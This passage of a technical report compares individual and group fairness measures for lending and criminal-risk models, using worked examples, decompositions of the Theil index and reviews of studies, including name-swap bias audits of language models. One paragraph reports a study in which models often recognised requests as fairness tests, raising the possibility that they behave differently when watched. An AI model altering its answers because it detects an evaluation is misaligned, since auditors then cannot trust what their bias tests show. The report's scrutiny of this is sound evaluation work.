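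The reversed-savings model is implausible, and assuming that a larger background factor means higher savings in both groups is enough to exclude it. But that assumption doesn't come from the data. Plečko and Bareinboim show that when the protected attribute affects other inputs, counterfactual fairness generally can't be computed from observed data, even with a correct diagram of which variables cause which.

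Kusner and colleagues respond by treating the causal model as a conjecture, which they revise when new data contradict it. Analysts can also assume less by building a predictor only from variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect. They then need to know which variables those are, but not the causal model's equations. If experts disagree, a developer can require approximate fairness under several causal models at once.

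Plečko and Bareinboim prefer to give up claims about single individuals. With a simplified diagram and some assumptions about unmeasured causes, they can estimate the average direct, indirect and spurious effects from data. Kusner and colleagues object that average causal measures can hide opposite effects on different people. Such a measure could be zero even if a model strongly favoured half the population and strongly harmed the other half.

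### Can anyone change race on its own?

Another objection is that race and gender aren't separate causes that one could change while the person stays the same. A person's race affects where they grow up and how others treat them from birth, and it comes from parents with histories of their own. No experiment could change all this, and it is unclear who the person would be with a different race. Mahajan calls defining such an intervention "fraught".

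Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible on its own even if nobody could make them all together. They argue that we can call unfairness real because plausible chains of causes lead from race to people's outcomes, whether or not anyone could manipulate them.

The reply is most convincing when someone specifies the links. "Would this applicant live elsewhere if landlords had treated both groups alike?" is a meaningful question, though hard to answer, and a test of the postcode rule may need nothing more. It remains unclear what it means to ask how the applicant's whole life would have gone in the other group. Kusner and colleagues also discuss experiments that randomise the names on job applications, and suggest that these change one specific thing, the race an employer perceives.

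### Swapping names for language models

Researchers now run the same experiment on language models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked fourteen models whether to invite candidates to a phone screen for 6,006 real American job postings. Each posting came with four pairs of invented candidates, 24,024 in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.

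The table shows five of the models. The gap is the acceptance rate for white names minus the rate for Black names. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of pairs in which the two candidates got different answers.

| Model | Release | Gap (percentage points) | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2024 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
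| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 2026 | −0.67 | 2.3% |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured white names. The thirteen later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names. Gao and colleagues think changes in how developers train models after the initial training may explain the reversal. They regard bias in either direction as unfair.

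The two columns of results measure different things, much as the group and causal discrimination scores do. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no gap, but its answer differed within 1,775 pairs, with 871 favouring the white name and 904 the Black one. Opposite biases may be cancelling, as they can in a group score, or the differences may be noise. Changing one white name to another might also change a close decision, and language models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt.

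*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites measurements of this noise in clinical decisions. Across six models, between 2.5% and 23.7% of pairs of identical runs led to different actions. A flip rate below a model's noise level is not evidence of discrimination. The same caution applies to the results of *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026), an audit of dental X-ray assessments. Adding demographic details changed the diagnosis in 3.2% of comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.4% for GPT-5.4 and 14.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

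Young and Matthews designed their own audit to allow for noise. They gave language models descriptions of patients in pain and varied the patient's race (four options) and sex (two), either stating them or implying them through a name. They compared each answer with the one for a white man on the same case and with the same random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices). They also measured how often the models' answers changed when the description stayed the same.

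Their larger study covered 17 models in 24 configurations, with six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. None of its 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests, and all the differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence on opioid decisions was weaker, because their smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The white male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and settings.

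Models may also recognise that they are being tested. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. When four applications were identical except for names that suggested different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. But they also gave equal rankings to applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference.

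Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also placed the names on applications of varying quality, where the models' responses seldom mentioned, without being asked, that this was a fairness test. None of the 36 planned comparisons, which included rankings, ratings and yes/no decisions, was significant after correction. They caution that a name is a weak signal of race and also suggests social class, so other signals might give different results.

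*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* tests what it describes as counterfactual fairness by changing one demographic detail in a patient's description. But the rest of the description stays fixed, so the test measures only the direct effect of that detail. It is therefore a version of the causal discrimination score, calculated on realistic cases that the researchers choose. Causal discrimination and counterfactual fairness agree only if nothing else in the description depends on the patient's identity.

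A test of counterfactual fairness would also have to change whatever that identity had affected, such as the schools and earlier jobs on a CV. In Gao and colleagues' audit, both candidates in a pair attended the same school. A model that marked down graduates of historically Black colleges would mark down both candidates equally, and the audit would show no gap between them.

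## Fairness to individuals and fairness between groups

Improving a measure of individual fairness can widen the gap between groups, narrow it or leave it unchanged, and closing that gap can improve or worsen individual fairness. We can calculate the relation exactly for the generalized entropy indices, which include the Theil index, because each index splits into inequality between groups and inequality within them. Consistency and other similarity-based measures don't split this way, so the evidence about them comes from experiments.

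### Splitting the index in two

Suppose group g contains n_g of the n people and has a mean benefit of μ_g, and let GE_α(g) be the index calculated on that group alone. Rearranging the formula for the index gives the group's average value of b^α:

$$\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g} b_i^{\alpha} = \mu_g^{\alpha}\left[1+\alpha(\alpha-1)\,GE_\alpha(g)\right].$$

The average for the whole population is the average of these group values, weighted by group size. Putting it into the formula for the whole population and separating the terms gives

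$$GE_\alpha = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\left(\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}\right)^{\alpha} GE_\alpha(g)}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left[\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\left(\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}\right)^{\alpha}-1\right]}_{\text{between groups}}.$$

The between-group part is the index we would get if everyone had their group's mean benefit.

Among the twenty applicants, the single-threshold rule wrongly refuses two members of A and wrongly accepts two members of B. The mean benefit is therefore 0.8 in A, 1.2 in B and 1 overall. With α = 2, the between-group part is

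$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.8^2+1.2^2}{2}-1\right) = 0.02.$$

Group A's index is 0.125 and its weight is ½ × 0.8² = 0.32, so it contributes 0.04. Group B's index is 0.056 and its weight is 0.72, so it also contributes 0.04. The within-group part is therefore 0.08 of the total 0.10.

The two weights add up to 1.04, so the within-group part isn't a true average. Jin and colleagues note that the weights are guaranteed to add up to 1 only when α is 0 or 1. For the Theil index, each group's weight is its share of the total benefit, here 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B.

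| Single-threshold rule | α = 2 | Theil index |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Within A | 0.040 | 0.089 |
| Within B | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| Total (before rounding the parts) | 0.100 | 0.139 |

The Theil index (α = 1) attributes about three times as much inequality to A as to B, because A's mistakes are wrongful refusals, which count for more when α is low. The between-group share of the total is 20% with α = 2 but 15% with the Theil index, so reports of that share should state α.

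### What the between-group part measures

A group's mean benefit equals 1 plus its acceptance rate minus its share of good labels. The between-group part is therefore 0 when every group's acceptance rate differs from its share of good labels by the same amount. Equal acceptance rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The label-copying rule accepts 70% of A and 30% of B, but its between-group part is 0 because these rates equal the groups' shares of good labels. The single-threshold rule accepts half of each group and has a between-group part of 0.02.

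The between-group part also depends on group sizes. In an example from Speicher and colleagues, everyone has label 0, with 70% of people in one group and 30% in the other. Each person has a benefit of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a false positive. If the false positive rate is 0.8 in the larger group and 0.6 in the smaller, the between-group part is 0.06. Swapping the rates lowers it to 0.04, although the difference between the rates is the same.

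Mistakes of opposite kinds can cancel out in a group's mean. Speicher and colleagues compare two unfair models using ten loan applicants in groups of two, four and four. One model makes four mistakes and the other makes six. The next table splits the index for each model.

| | Four-mistake model | Six-mistake model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean benefit in each group | 1, 1.25, 0.75 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Between groups (α = 2) | 0.025 | 0 |
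| Within groups | 0.175 | 0.300 |
| Total | 0.200 | 0.300 |

The six-mistake model is wrong about everyone in the group of two and about half of each larger group. Its between-group part is still 0, because each group has as many false positives as false negatives. Jin and colleagues prove that the between-group part is 0 whenever false positives make up the same share of every group and so do false negatives. It can also be 0 when these shares differ widely, as they do for the six-mistake model.

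A developer who looked only at the between-group part would choose the six-mistake model, while one who compared acceptance rates would choose the four-mistake model, which accepts half of each group. The four-mistake model has a better total but a worse between-group part, so improving an individual measure can also worsen a measure of group fairness.

### Finer groups and a proof about optimisation

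Dividing groups into subgroups can raise the between-group part of the index but never lower it. If everyone received the mean benefit of their subgroup, the index would equal the between-group part for the subgroups. That index can be split into inequality between the original groups and inequality within them. The original groups' means haven't changed, so the part between them is the same as before, and any inequality within them can only add to it.

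For example, we can split groups A and B by savings, into levels 1 to 5 and levels 6 to 10. Under the single-threshold rule, the mean benefits are then 0.6 and 1 in A, and 1 and 1.4 in B, and the between-group part doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. If each of the twenty applicants is a separate group, it reaches the total of 0.10. A small between-group share may therefore mean only that the analyst chose broad groups.

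Speicher and colleagues also proved that minimising the between-group part alone can raise the total. Among the models that are accurate enough, let T be the one with the lowest total, with ties broken by the lowest between-group part, and let G be the one with the lowest between-group part. If their between-group parts differ, G's is lower. G's total must then be higher than T's, because if the totals were equal, the tie-break would have ruled out T. G's within-group part must therefore be higher than T's, by more than its between-group part is lower.

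This proof compares G with the best possible model, not with the model a developer had before adding a group constraint. Reducing the gap between groups could still improve on an ordinary classifier, but only an experiment can show whether it does. Limiting the total is safer in one respect, because neither part can be negative, so neither can exceed the total.

### The COMPAS experiments

Speicher and colleagues divided the defendants in the COMPAS data by gender and race, and calculated both parts of the index with α = 2 at different decision thresholds. For logistic regression, the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01, while the total reached almost 0.6, which is roughly what a court would get by detaining nearly everyone. At the most accurate threshold, the total was 0.145, so the between-group part made up at most about 7% of it.

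A small between-group part can reflect a large gap between groups, because it depends on the square of the gap. For two groups of equal size with an overall mean benefit of 1, a gap of d between their mean benefits gives a between-group part of d²/8, so a value of 0.01 corresponds to a gap of 0.28. For example, if 50% of each group had good labels, the model might accept 64% of one group and 36% of the other. COMPAS has more than two groups, of different sizes, so this isn't an estimate of the gap there, but it is a reason not to dismiss a between-group part just because it is a small fraction of the total.

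Speicher and colleagues suspected that the between-group part was small because there were so few groups. When they formed more groups by combining gender, race and age, its share of the total rose, as the theory implies. The random forest had a much smaller between-group share than the other two classifiers for gender and for gender combined with age, although all three had similar accuracy and similar totals. A developer could use such a difference to choose between models with little effect on accuracy or the total.

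They then tested what happens when training reduces a gap between groups. They used a method by Zafar and colleagues to try to equalise false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. The method limits how strongly race may correlate with a quantity based on the model's mistakes. A multiplier sets the limit, from 1 (no constraint) to 0 (the strictest), and the researchers trained a logistic regression at each step of 0.05.

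As the constraint tightened, the between-group part of inequality fell, but inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. Total inequality also rose between multipliers of 0.8 and 0.6, and at some settings it was higher than with no constraint. So reducing a group gap can, in practice, make the overall distribution of benefits more unequal. This evidence comes from one method on one dataset, and the total did not rise at every step.

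### Blurring the data

Similarity-based measures can improve while the gap between groups grows. In *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on anonymised data. They tested k-anonymity, which replaces exact values with broader categories, or removes records, until each remaining record matches at least k − 1 others. They also tested two stricter methods, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness, which restrict how the sensitive values may be distributed within each set of matching records.

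The experiments used classifiers trained on the Adult income data, COMPAS and a newer census dataset called ACSIncome, with the anonymisation parameter k ranging from 1 (no anonymisation) to 100. Each experiment ran 40 times. The group fairness measures compared accuracy, acceptance rates and true positive rates (the share of people with good labels whom the model accepts) between groups. The individual fairness measure compared each person's prediction with those of the 100 nearest neighbours.

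On the Adult dataset, with gender as the protected attribute, fairness between groups worsened sharply between k = 1 and k = 100. The gap in true positive rates rose from 0.2 to nearly 0.8, and the gap in acceptance rates rose from 0.38 to almost 0.68. The increases were slight when race was the protected attribute. At least two of the three group measures also worsened on each of the other datasets. The abstract describes the damage as up to "four orders of magnitude", but the largest change described in the text is about fourfold.

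Meanwhile, the average difference between neighbours' predictions fell to nearly zero once k reached 10. This measure is close to one minus the pairwise version of consistency, except that closer neighbours have more weight. The other individual results are less clear:

- The largest difference in predictions relative to distance, an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, often got worse under k-anonymity for k between 2 and 50.
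- A score for agreement within neighbourhoods fell, which Arcolezi and colleagues count as an improvement. But their printed formula counts agreements, so by that formula a fall would mean less agreement.
- For ACSIncome, the text reports that the average difference worsened and then that it improved on all three datasets.

Anonymisation can have both effects in the example of the twenty applicants. Suppose a bank replaces every savings level with "1 to 10" but keeps the postcodes. Ten people now share each record, so the data are 10-anonymous. A model trained on the labels accepts everyone in A's postcode, where 70% have good labels, and refuses everyone in B's, where 30% do. Compared with the label-copying rule, the gap in acceptance rates rises from 0.4 to 1.0, and the gap in true positive rates rises from 0 to 1.0.

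On the blurred records, this model has perfect consistency, because people with identical records always get the same decision. On the original savings levels with k = 1, its consistency is 0, because applicants with the same savings get different decisions depending on their group. Anonymisation removed the information that would reveal the unequal treatment. Arcolezi and colleagues likewise attribute the better individual scores to more uniform inputs, and warn that the scores may not reflect fairer treatment. They recommend moderate anonymisation settings, such as k = 10, and checking individual cases.

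### Smoothing predictions over a graph

Individual and group measures can also improve together. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* describes a method that links people in a network and moves each person's score towards the scores of those they are linked to. The choice of links determines what kind of fairness the method promotes:

- A nearest-neighbour graph links each person to the k most similar people, which promotes consistency.
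- A unit-ball graph links everyone within a fixed distance of each other.
- A subset graph adds an artificial member to represent each protected group, links it to the whole group and links the representatives together. This pulls the groups' average scores towards each other.

The researchers also combined the subset graph with each of the other two. The table gives the average change from plain logistic regression on German credit, COMPAS and Adult, in percentage points. Inconsistency is one minus consistency, and negative numbers in the last two columns are improvements.

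| Graph | Accuracy | Gap in acceptance rates | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | −1.7 | −13.2 | −4.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour and subset | −1.6 | +0.9 | −2.7 |
| Unit-ball | −1.4 | −5.8 | −0.8 |
| Unit-ball and subset | −0.1 | +6.4 | −0.5 |
| Subset | −2.7 | −11.0 | −1.7 |

The nearest-neighbour graph did best on both kinds of fairness, although its links are chosen without regard to group fairness. The combined graphs, designed for both, did not reduce the gap between groups. The researchers think the nearest-neighbour graph linked people across groups, and that the unit-ball graph did so less because its radius is fixed.

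The twenty applicants fit this explanation. Suppose we pair each applicant with the one in the other group who has the same savings, and average their decisions under label-copying. Both applicants at each of savings levels 4 to 7 then have a 50% chance of a loan, and the gap in acceptance rates falls from 0.4 to 0. If we instead average the decisions of pairs who share a postcode, the gap stays at 0.4.

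These results are weaker evidence than they look, partly because the researchers chose the settings for each graph by maximising accuracy minus the gap in acceptance rates minus inconsistency, which favoured models that did well on both kinds of fairness. Only the nearest-neighbour graph improved consistency by more than the reported spread. In 100 runs on simulated data, nearest-neighbour smoothing reduced median inconsistency by 33%, but the gap between groups stayed about the same as for logistic regression, and the combined graphs tended to widen it.

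The paper also reports that all five graphs improved generalized entropy. But accuracy fell for every graph, and the index should rise when accuracy falls, because the paper uses benefits of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake. The paper's general formula has its sign reversed, which probably explains the apparent improvement.

### Binns: one disagreement, two families of measures

The experiments show individual and group measures diverging, but not that they express opposed principles. Binns (2020) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the principles are not opposed. Binns imagines an employer who adjusts a hiring model because it favours men. A man who is then refused an interview complains that women with very similar qualifications got one. This looks like a choice between fairness to him and fairness to women as a group.

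According to Binns, the real disagreement is about why men and women had different scores. If women face obstacles that lower their scores, a man and a woman with the same score aren't equally qualified, and the man has no complaint even under individual fairness. If the difference comes from people's own choices, he does have a complaint, but some group measures would support it too. Binns pairs the measures accordingly:

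| Assumed cause of the difference | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity based on unadjusted scores | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity based on scores adjusted by group | Equal acceptance rates |

Equal calibration means a predicted risk is equally accurate for each group, so it permits different acceptance rates when the groups' outcomes differ. An adjusted similarity metric corrects scores for disadvantage before comparing people, as in Fleisher's example of a university that adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores.

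Binns also rejects the idea that individual fairness respects people as individuals in a way that group fairness can't. An individually fair model still gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. Someone who objects to all generalisation should want a person to judge each case on its own, taking into account facts that no model has as an input.

The example of the twenty applicants supports much of this argument. An analyst who believes that the labels record the loan officers' prejudice can compare people by savings and require equal acceptance rates, and the single-threshold rule meets both requirements (with consistency measured at k = 1). An analyst who trusts the labels can compare people by label and accept a gap in acceptance rates that matches the labels, and label-copying meets both of those requirements. The individual and group requirements conflict when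 an analyst compares people by savings but trusts the labels when comparing groups. The anonymisation results also fit Binns's argument, since the individual scores improved only because they were calculated from blurred records.

Even when people agree on the cause of a difference between groups, individual fairness and group fairness can conflict. Suppose a college has adjusted its applicants' scores for disadvantage, and two groups now have the same average of 1500. Everyone in one group has exactly 1500, while half of the other group have 1400 and half have 1600. A cutoff of 1550 treats people with the same adjusted score identically, but it accepts nobody from the first group and half of the second. It therefore satisfies the individual measure and fails the group measure, although both come from the same row of Binns's table.

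The four-mistake and six-mistake models are another difficulty for Binns. The between-group part and the total rank the models differently, and a difference in worldview can't explain this because both use the same labels and the same benefits. Binns could fairly reply that minimising one part of a quantity and ignoring the rest is the blunt use of measures that the paper criticises, but a developer would still need to calculate both parts to notice the problem.

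### Eva: a Lipschitz condition for groups

In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva (2024) also finds a common idea behind the two families, but concludes that group measures express it better. Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who really have the predicted trait. Half of the requirement is that the difference in average scores be no greater than the difference in base rates. That half has the same form as the Lipschitz condition, but compares groups instead of individuals.

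The other half requires the difference in scores to be no smaller. Eva defends it with an example in which women reoffend much less often than men, but a model predicts similar rates for both.

Eva prefers the group version because base rates readily measure how similar two groups are, whereas nobody has a principled way to measure how similar two people are. If a second algorithm learns the similarity metric, someone must check that algorithm for fairness too. Equally accurate algorithms may also rely on different features and so produce different metrics.

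In the generalized entropy index, a group's mean benefit is 1 plus its average prediction minus its base rate. Two groups therefore have the same mean benefit exactly when their average predictions differ by as much as their base rates do, which is Eva's criterion of base rate tracking. The between-group part of the index measures how far a model departs from this criterion, if the labels give the true base rates.

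The result for the twenty applicants depends on that condition. The postcode rule passes under the recorded labels, because its acceptance rate is 40 percentage points higher for A than for B and the base rates differ by the same amount. If the labels reflect prejudice and the applicants who would really repay are those at level 6 or higher in both groups, the true base rates are equal and the rule fails. Using base rates avoids having to choose a similarity metric, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the labels.

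Eva acknowledges that the criterion may miss bias when base rates differ, but argues that fairness criteria are meant to assess the algorithm, not how its data were produced. Eva adds that the Lipschitz condition does no better, because a metric based on predictive features would treat members of the two groups as dissimilar. This is true of a metric learned from the recorded labels, but the postcode rule fails the condition under a metric based only on savings.

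Eva also claims that group criteria can diagnose unfairness at least as well as individual ones. The hardest case for this claim is a model that swaps the scores of a well-qualified and a poorly qualified member of the same group, because the swap leaves the group's average unchanged. Eva answers that if the model swaps many scores, other group criteria, such as equal error rates, will usually reveal the problem.

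Group measures don't detect unfairness to individuals if the same thing happens in every group. Suppose that everyone at level 6 or higher would repay, and a lender accepts only those people, except that in both groups it refuses the applicant at level 10 and accepts the one at level 1. Acceptance rates, false positive rates and false negative rates are all equal between the groups, and the model tracks the base rates perfectly. With α = 2 the index is 0.10, all of it from inequality within groups, and with savings as the only feature and k = 5, consistency falls from 0.92 to 0.68. Eva grants that such a swap is unfair to the well-qualified applicant but doubts that it is unfair to the group. The two refused applicants at level 10 would still have a complaint, which only the individual measures detect.

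## Where the three measures agree and where they conflict

The next table shows all three measures for the five lending rules. Consistency uses savings as the only feature. The best score is 1 for consistency and 0 for the other two.

| Rule | Consistency, k = 1 | Consistency, k = 5 | Theil index | Causal discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-copying | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Single-threshold | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.139 | 0 |
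| Postcode | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.057 | 0 |
| Reject-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0 |

Label-copying has a perfect Theil index but the worst causal discrimination score, and it ties with the postcode rule for the worst consistency. Single-threshold has a perfect causal discrimination score and high consistency, but only reject-all has a worse Theil index. Accept-all scores well on all three measures, even though half of its decisions are wrong.

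No rule can be perfect on all three measures here. A Theil index of 0 requires everyone to have the same benefit, and because the labels are mixed, that is possible only if every decision matches its label. Such a rule refuses the four members of group B at savings levels 4 to 7 but accepts their twins, the members of group A with the same savings, so its consistency at k = 1 is 0.6.

If everyone at level 6 or higher in both groups were labelled good instead, single-threshold would be perfect on all three measures at k = 1. The conflict in the table comes entirely from the labels at levels 4 to 7, so the choice between label-copying and single-threshold depends mostly on whether those labels are right.

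### One case of exact agreement

For four of the five rules, consistency at k = 1 equals one minus the causal discrimination score. The postcode rule is the exception. For yes/no decisions without chance, this equality always holds under four conditions:

- The protected attribute has two values.
- The data contain every combination of attribute values exactly once.
- The distance ignores the protected attribute, and is 0 only for people who match in everything else.
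- k is 1, and nobody counts as their own neighbour.

To prove it, take any person i. Exactly one other person, i′, matches i in everything except the protected attribute. The distance between them is 0 and everyone else is further away, so i′ is i's nearest neighbour. But i′ is also the altered copy that a causal test would compare with i. The gap between their decisions is 1 if changing the attribute flips the decision and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging over all n people gives

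$$1-\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat{y}_i-\hat{y}_{i'}| = \frac{\text{inputs whose decision flips}}{n} = \text{causal score}.$$

The twenty applicants meet these conditions if group and savings are the only attributes. The postcode rule uses a third attribute, so there are forty possible combinations, and the applicants cover only half of them. Twins live in different postcodes, so consistency compares people who differ in two attributes, while the causal test changes only one. The postcode rule has a consistency of 1.00 when all forty combinations are included and the distance takes postcode into account, so the two measures agree again.

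With more than two groups, consistency and the causal discrimination score can differ widely even on complete data. If a lender accepts applicants from 41 countries and refuses those from one other, each applicant has 41 counterparts who differ only in country, so k is set to 41. An accepted applicant's decision differs from that of one counterpart, a gap of 1/41, and a refused applicant's differs from that of all 41, a gap of 1. The average gap is 2/42, so consistency is about 0.95, but the causal score is 1 because every applicant has a counterpart who received the opposite decision.

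The condition that every combination of inputs appears is the one that fails most badly in real data. Datasets cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so most people have no exact counterpart in the other group, and their nearest neighbours differ from them in ways besides group membership that might explain a different decision.

The causal discrimination score can miss places where decisions flip, because most of the random inputs it tests resemble nobody in the data. *FairLay-ML* (2023) drew 50,000 uniformly random inputs for each test and often got a causal score of 0, even when the training data clearly pointed to regions where decisions flip. It concludes that uniform sampling is not an accurate model for this kind of analysis.

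### Perfect on one measure, bad on another

Each of the three measures can give a perfect score while either of the others gives a bad one. Two more rules for the twenty applicants help to show this. The postcode-only rule lends to everyone in A's postcode and nobody else. The segregating rule lends only to applicants who live in their own group's postcode, and it lends to all of them.

| Rule | Perfect on | Bad on |
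|---|---|---|
| Reject-all | Consistency (1.00) | Theil index (0.693) |
| Label-copying | Theil index (0) | Consistency (0.60 at k = 1) |
| Label-copying | Theil index (0) | Causal score (0.4) |
| Reject-all | Causal score (0) | Theil index (0.693) |
| Postcode-only | Causal score (0) | Consistency (0 at k = 1) |
| Segregating | Consistency (1.00) | Causal score (1.0) |

The segregating rule accepts all twenty applicants because each lives in their own group's postcode, so its consistency is perfect for any distance and any k. But changing the group on any of the forty possible forms flips the decision. The rule would refuse any applicant who moved to the other group's postcode, and nobody could tell this from the bank's past decisions.

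If every member of A had a good label and every member of B a bad one, a rule that copied the labels would do much worse on two of the measures. Its consistency at k = 1 would fall to 0 and its causal score would rise to 1, but its Theil index would stay perfect.

### Three tests for a measure of individual fairness

Ben-David and colleagues ask what makes a fairness requirement individual in the first place. They describe a university applicant who is rejected, studies elsewhere and graduates with distinction. This suggests that the university made a mistake, but a mistake about one person isn't yet unfair. The applicant has a stronger case if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades. From this idea they develop three tests:

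- **Comparison.** A requirement must count every rule as fair if the population contains only one kind of person. The result may depend only on decisions about people in the population.
- **Evidence.** If a rule is unfair, a small set of people must be enough to prove it, however the rule treats everyone else.
- **Mistreatment.** Any such set must identify who in it was mistreated.

They require every fairness notion to pass the comparison test and use the evidence test to separate individual notions from group ones. In their assessment, the Lipschitz condition passes the evidence test with two people but fails the mistreatment test, because it forbids different treatment without specifying which treatment is worse. Meritocratic fairness, which forbids preferring a less qualified person to a more qualified one, passes all three tests.

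They also propose a new requirement that passes all three. If a model accepts several people, it must accept anyone whose features lie between theirs. Label-copying violates this on savings because it accepts the members of A at levels 4 and 10 but refuses the member of B at level 5. A rule lending only to the poorest half of each group would satisfy the requirement, a weakness they don't discuss.

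Ben-David and colleagues don't apply their tests to consistency, the Theil index or the causal discrimination score. In the last three rows of the next table, this report applies their definitions to these measures, counting a perfect score as fair and any other score as unfair.

| Requirement | Comparison | Evidence | Mistreatment | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz condition | Pass | Pass | Fail | Their assessment |
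| Equal acceptance rates | Pass | Fail | Fail | Their assessment |
| Consistency of 1 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Derived from their definitions |
| Theil index of 0 | Pass, with an exception | Pass | Pass | Derived from their definitions |
| Causal score of 0 | Pass only on all possible inputs | Pass | Fail | Derived from their definitions |

Consistency fails the evidence test because newcomers can change who a person's neighbours are. Single-threshold scores 0.92 at k = 5 because applicants at level 5 have neighbours at level 6 who got loans. Suppose four more people apply at each of these levels and get the same decisions as those already there. Everyone at levels 5 and 6 now has five neighbours at their own level, so the score rises to 1.00 even though nothing has changed for the original twenty applicants. A version that compared each person with everyone within a fixed distance would pass,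 because newcomers couldn't remove anyone from the comparison.

The Theil index passes the evidence test easily, since two people with different benefits prove that it is above 0. But those two people need not have anything in common. If a bank wrongly refuses one applicant, any correctly judged applicant can serve as the comparison. The rejected student could therefore prove unfairness by pointing to any correct admission. This makes it harder to distinguish mistakes from unfairness, which was the purpose of the comparison test.

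The exception in the table arises when everyone has the same record but some have different labels. If they all get the same decision, their benefits differ.

The Theil index also counts whoever has the lower benefit as worse off. Oddly, this means that a creditworthy borrower who gets a loan counts as mistreated compared with an uncreditworthy one who gets the same loan.

The causal score fails the comparison test on the twenty applicants. Label-copying and the postcode rule make the same decisions about all of them, so the test requires the same result for both, but only label-copying scores above 0. On the full set of forty inputs, the two rules make different decisions and the score passes. The score also passes the evidence test with one input and its altered copy. However, the refused input may describe an invented person, in which case no real person has been wronged.

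Consistency and the causal score could pass the mistreatment test if analysts specified that a loan is better than a refusal. Ben-David and colleagues point out that this also lets analysts compare groups. Under label-copying, four of the ten members of B but no members of A were refused a loan that their twin received, a difference that consistency doesn't show.

Counting mistreated people can give a very different result from measuring disagreement between decisions. Suppose a lender accepts only one of ten similar applicants. Ben-David and colleagues' method counts the nine others as mistreated, and each of them might sue. Another of their scores is the smallest share of decisions that would have to change to make the rule fair, which here is only 10%. Consistency with k = 9 is 0.8, or 0.2 below a perfect score, which is closer to 10% than to 90%. The smallest change is a poor repair,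 because it takes the loan away from the one person who got it and helps nobody.

### Which complaint each measure supports

The three measures suit different complaints, and an analyst needs different information to check each one.

| | Consistency | Theil index | Causal discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Similarity metric | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
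| Running the model on new inputs | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Complaint | "People like me got a different answer." | "I got less than I deserved, and others didn't." | "I'd have got a different answer in the other group." |

*Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022), a guide to choosing metrics, notes that similarity is difficult to define, but that similarity-based fairness has the advantage of not requiring anyone to choose a protected attribute. Its main objection to methods based on causal graphs is that the graph is usually unknown, which isn't a problem for the causal discrimination score because it doesn't need a graph.

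Whether a refused applicant's complaint is supported depends on the measure. Under label-copying, the member of B refused a loan at savings level 5 can complain that similar people got loans and that a member of A would have been accepted. Consistency and the causal score support this complaint, but the Theil index doesn't, because the refusal matches the label. If the postcode rule refuses the same person, the causal score doesn't support the complaint either.

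The third case is the member of A at level 5, whom single-threshold refuses despite a good label. This person's benefit is 0, so the Theil index supports the complaint. The causal score doesn't, because single-threshold would also have refused a member of B with the same savings. Consistency gives the complaint no support at k = 1 but some at k = 5, where two of the five neighbours have loans.

### Comparisons on trained models

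The three measures often appear together, but there is less evidence from trained models than one would expect about where they agree or conflict. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, computed all three on the same neural networks. They applied twelve methods for improving fairness to the Adult, COMPAS and German credit data, with two protected attributes per dataset, giving 72 combinations. They counted a conflict whenever they estimated that a method improved one measure and worsened another.

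The next table shows their combined counts. The average odds difference is a group measure, the mean of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates.

| Measure | Conflicts with accuracy | Conflicts with average odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 16 of 72 | 26 of 72 |
| Theil index | 15 of 72 | 22 of 72 |
| Causal discrimination score | 7 of 72 | 20 of 72 |

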